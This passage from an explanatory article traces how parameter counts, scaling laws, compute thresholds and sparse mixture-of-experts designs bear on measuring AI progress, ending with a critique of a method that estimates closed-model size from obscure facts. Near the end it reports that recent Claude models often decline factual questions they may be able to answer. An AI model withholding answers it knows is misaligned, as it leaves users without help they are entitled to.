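The refit strengthened the practical advice. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and DeepMind's own training of Chinchilla. The new constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the main results hold up. However, Besiroglu and colleagues mention work suggesting that developers with better text need fewer tokens per parameter.

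At 20 tokens per parameter, a 100-trillion-parameter model would need 2,000 trillion tokens. Researchers at Epoch AI, which published the refit, estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, less than a sixth of that amount. Training the model would take about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly 60,000 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The largest model in Hoffmann and colleagues' projections had 10 trillion parameters and would need 216 trillion tokens and over 22,000 times Gopher's compute.

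### GPT-4 without a number

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and withheld its size, citing competition and safety. The news site Semafor reported that month that the model had one trillion parameters. In July the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported about 1.8 trillion, in a mixture-of-experts design. OpenAI has confirmed neither figure. Both are several times GPT-3's parameter count but a small fraction of the rumored 100 trillion.

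Outsiders had to estimate GPT-4's size indirectly. In the forum thread *GPT-4 Specs*, one participant assumed that each copy of GPT-4 ran on a single machine with 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, which could hold at most 343 billion parameters at two bytes each. Another participant applied the Chinchilla rule to Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute and got about 400 billion.

Both estimates were reasonable but may have been far too low. The memory limit doesn't apply if OpenAI splits each copy of the model across several machines. The Chinchilla rule describes dense models, and a mixture of experts can have several times as many total parameters as active ones. If SemiAnalysis was right, the compute and the best scaling law of the time weren't enough to estimate the parameter count.

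In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, probably its largest model yet, Altman said at an MIT event that "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Meyer (2023) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*. He argued that developers should aim for capability, preferably with fewer parameters or several smaller models working together if those could provide it. Meyer noted that cost was a likely motive too, as GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train.

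### From parameters to compute, and doubts about compute

Lawmakers used training compute to single out the most powerful models. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. They can also designate a model below that threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, which still include the number of parameters. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's training data.

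Compute is a better measure than parameter count because it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training text, but developers can still use compute inefficiently. The hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to cross all these thresholds, but would predict text only about as well as Chinchilla, which took 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

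In December 2026, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish raised the opposite problem, that a very capable model may need less compute than the thresholds assume. They had helped make size the measure of progress as the first two authors on the 2020 scaling paper, and had since co-founded Anthropic. McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in what models can do has come from algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning computation into capability.

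机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments and producing training data use so much of it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for laws to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

The disclosure worried people who hope to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum user asked whether clusters too small to monitor might already be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in the disclosure allows for Anthropic's largest model to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He added that the implications depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. For example, if Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP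 and newer methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use loss itself as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety limits. In response, Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. But he objected that companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, and that much recent progress has come from that stage.

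*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses of 0.902 to 0.904, on a scale specific to OpenAI. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

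## Trillion-parameter models in 2025 and 2026, and what the count still measures

Outside estimates suggest that the leading models shrank in 2023 and 2024 to well below the 1.8 trillion parameters that SemiAnalysis had reported for GPT-4. In 2025 developers began advertising trillion-parameter models again. The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count.

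| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 97% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 96% |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Mistral | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 95% |

The sizes of the three Chinese models come from their technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026). The figures for the French model come from Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

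These totals would not have looked remarkable in 2021. Google's Switch-C had almost as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only Kimi K3 is larger than Wu Dao 2.0. But developers now train such models more thoroughly. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. By the rule of six, training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13)).

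| | GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.6 trillion | 9 |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 49 billion | 0.28 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 33 trillion | 110 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 31 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 and took 31 times as much compute to train. It uses less than a third as much compute per token, so all of the increase came from training on more text. Total parameter count is a poor guide to training compute even among the new models. V4-Pro has 1.6 times as many parameters as Kimi K2 but took over three times as much compute to train.

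### Size as an advertisement

Moonshot has made size part of its marketing. Its launch post for Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) rounds 2.8 trillion parameters up to "the world's first open 3T-class model" and says that for nine of the previous twelve months its models "have set the upper bound of open-model sizes". The government of Beijing, where Moonshot has its headquarters, also promoted the model's size in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026).

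Elon Musk has said that models in xAI's Grok series have 1.5, 2 and 2.5 trillion parameters, and he plans others with 6 and 10 trillion. But in November 2026, the International Business Times reported, he said that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Opus 5.5, so nobody outside the company can say whether it is larger or smaller than Grok 4.8.

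Moonshot likewise acknowledges that, overall, K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two more models of undisclosed size. The company also says K3's design, training methods and data make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability, so size alone can't explain K3's improvement over K2.

Among open-weight models, whose sizes are known, the larger one doesn't always score higher either. Mistral published a chart of scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming through a command line, in which Mistral Large 4 scores 41% and Kimi K3, nearly three times its size, scores 21%. Three weeks earlier, a preview of the Mistral model had scored 28%. According to Stanciuc, the 13-point gain came from additional reinforcement learning, which adds no parameters. This is only one benchmark, and Mistral had an incentive to choose a flattering one, but the gain shows that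 a model can improve substantially at a task without getting larger.

### Why developers add experts

The scaling laws for sparse models explain why developers store 30 times as many parameters as are active for each token, even if the active parameters determine how much compute training takes.

Kaplan and Hoffmann balanced two quantities, parameters and tokens. In 2025 Abnar and colleagues added a third, sparsity. They found that for a fixed amount of training compute, as sparsity rises, the best model has more total parameters, fewer active ones, and lower loss. The loss falls partly because using fewer active parameters leaves compute for more training tokens.

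Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a new scaling law at Amazon using models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. They found that when compute was the only constraint, loss kept falling as sparsity rose, so the best model was always the sparsest one their data covered. For a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, that model had a sparsity of 98.5%.

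Developers rent chips by the hour, and a chip never spends all of that time on useful arithmetic. Very sparse models waste more of it because each token's data has to travel to its experts' chips and back, and because small experts give each chip many small multiplications, which it handles inefficiently. Sarkar and colleagues therefore built a second model, which predicts how much useful arithmetic a given cluster would do for each design.

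They then gave the combined system a realistic budget of five days on four servers with Nvidia B200 chips. Designs with sparsity above 96% could not finish the 3.3 × 10^21 operations in that time. The best design for the cluster was less sparse than the scaling law alone implied, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design on the same hardware. This difference is slightly larger than the one the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts between Chinchilla and Gopher. Training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed that the ranking of designs changes when one measures hardware time instead of the number of operations.

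The models in the first table leave 95% to 97% of their parameters unused, which is close to the 96% limit in this example. The match may be partly coincidence, since the limit depends on the cluster, and Moonshot and DeepSeek train on far larger ones. Still, it is some evidence that total parameter counts now reflect what hardware can handle, as well as what lowers the loss.

A model's sparsity depends on whether one counts experts or parameters. The *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face lists 896 experts, of which each token uses 16, or 1.8%. But each token uses 3.7% of the parameters, because it also passes through attention layers and two shared experts that process every token. Moonshot describes K3 as a step toward greater sparsity. That may be true in terms of experts, but K3 uses a slightly larger share of its parameters per token than K2 did.

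Running one of these models still requires enough memory to hold all of its parameters. Kimi K3 stores most of its parameters in a four-bit format, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. Kimi recommends running it on at least 64 chips. Mistral offers a compressed version of Large 4 that runs on four chips.

### Reasoning and knowledge in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, alongside V4-Pro. It has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, almost as many as V4-Pro. How much parameters appear to matter depends greatly on whether Flash is compared with its predecessor or with V4-Pro.

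DeepSeek-V3.2, the predecessor, has over 600 billion parameters. Flash has less than half as many, but in DeepSeek's internal tests its untuned version beat the untuned V3.2 on most benchmarks. Better architecture and training more than made up for the difference in size.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tests if it can write out more intermediate steps before answering. At its highest setting, Flash also roughly matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning. It falls behind V4-Pro on knowledge tests, which DeepSeek attributes to Flash's smaller size. On agent tasks, Flash matches V4-Pro on several benchmarks but trails it on the hardest ones.

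This makes intuitive sense, because a model with more time can check a proof or try a second approach, but it can't work out the year a provincial museum opened if it never stored the date. Fedus and colleagues noticed a similar split between knowledge and reasoning in 2021. But comparing Flash and Pro doesn't isolate the effect of total parameters, because Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters. Separating the two effects requires many models with different combinations of total and active parameters.

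### Measuring size by obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) includes results from such a set of models. Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, collected the results while looking for a way to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The usual method works backward from a model's speed and price, and can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Li proposed asking the model about obscure facts instead.

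The idea depends on a limit to how much a parameter can store. Li cites one estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter and another of 3.6. If a university could have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, so storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, or roughly three to five parameters. Better training can't reduce that number by much, because the date can't be derived from a rule. A model that knows a great many such facts therefore needs a great many parameters.

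Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. "What is the capital of Portugal?" is in the first. A question in the fourth asks when the National Pingtung University of Education was founded, and one in the fifth asks for computer scientist Martina Zitterbart's research field and an example of her work. Six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. For example, a question went into the second tier if the second-smallest model could answer it and the smallest could not. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six got right.

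The paper appeared in April 2026, and Li later revised it. In the revised version, he fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = a + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters)

A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher on the test. Size explains 91% of the variation in scores. When Li hid each model in turn and estimated its size from its score, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and 72% were within a factor of two. Some estimates were much further off, including about 490 billion for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron and 18 billion for Meta's 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout.

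For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained only 41%. This fits the idea that facts are spread across all the experts, including the ones a given token doesn't use.

Letting models reason before answering raised scores by only 2.3 points on average across 30 models, and it made no difference on the hardest questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was an exception and gained 17 points, so some models evidently store facts that they don't retrieve without reasoning first.

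### The densing law

Li presented his results as a refutation of the "densing law", which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024. They defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score, so a model with 7 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2. Across 29 open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or 3.5 in the version Li cites. At that rate, a new model would match a model from a year earlier that was ten times its size.

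If the law held for obscure facts, scores on Li's test should have risen by about 1.3 points a month for models of the same size. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found a rise of 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend more on reasoning, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month. A small model from 2026 can therefore be far better at science problems than a 2024 model of the same size but no better at recalling obscure facts.

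The densing law concerned benchmarks of general ability, not recall of obscure facts, so it is too strong to say it has been refuted. But it is a measure of progress per parameter that ignores training compute, so it doesn't show whether the gains came from better methods or from developers training small models for longer, and both may well have contributed.

### From 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion

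Li originally estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, a claim that spread on social media. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), two users of the forum LessWrong, Sturb and LawrenceC, reran his code and got about 1.5 trillion after correcting two problems.

The first was in the scoring. Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could get a negative score on a tier. His paper said he kept negative scores, but his code raised them to zero. This raised the average score of large models only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.57. But small models guess a lot, and the average for those with under a billion parameters rose from −0.39 to 0.05.

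That distorted the estimates for the largest models too. Li estimated the size of GPT-5.5 by extending the line through the open-weight models. Raising the scores of small models made the line flatter, so each point by which GPT-5.5 beat the open models added many more parameters to the estimate.

The second problem was that many questions had no single correct answer. The two critics, who call themselves Benjamin and Lawrence in the post, flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, mostly hard ones. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two published scientists. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons.

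They warned readers not to take 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5, because they thought the large change in the estimate showed that the method was unreliable. But three of Li's results held up in every check they tried: knowledge of obscure facts rises steadily with size, it has not improved over time at a given size, and total parameters predict it better than active ones. They thought the last result was weaker than it looked, partly because most of the mixture-of-experts models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to show well how active parameters affect knowledge. Even so, a sparse model with 600 billion total parameters knew about as much as a dense model of that size would.

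In reply to the criticism, Li said that he and his AI agents had produced the paper, code and website in about four days without outside review. He also listed estimates of GPT-5.5's size, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under different reasonable choices of scoring and comparison models. He wrote that "no single point estimate is honest" and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

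The revised paper no longer penalizes wrong answers, which eliminates negative scores and the question of how to treat them. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions and now reports ranges. His new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion that includes both the critics' figure and the original one. Even this range may be too narrow, because the only models above a trillion parameters used to fit the line are DeepSeek-V4-Pro and recent versions of Kimi K2. Kimi K3 would be a good test of whether the line holds for larger models.

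The new scoring gives a model that declines to answer the same score as one that doesn't know, and more large models won't fix this. Recent Claude models decline often. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, a drop of more than 80% in two releases. Li thinks it more likely that the newer models know the facts but are more reluctant to state them than that Anthropic shrank its model that much, and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

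A commenter on the critique suggested that developers may eventually stop training models on very obscure facts, which have little economic value, and use more synthetic data and reinforcement learning instead. A test of obscure facts would then underestimate the size of new models, even if they answered every question they could.
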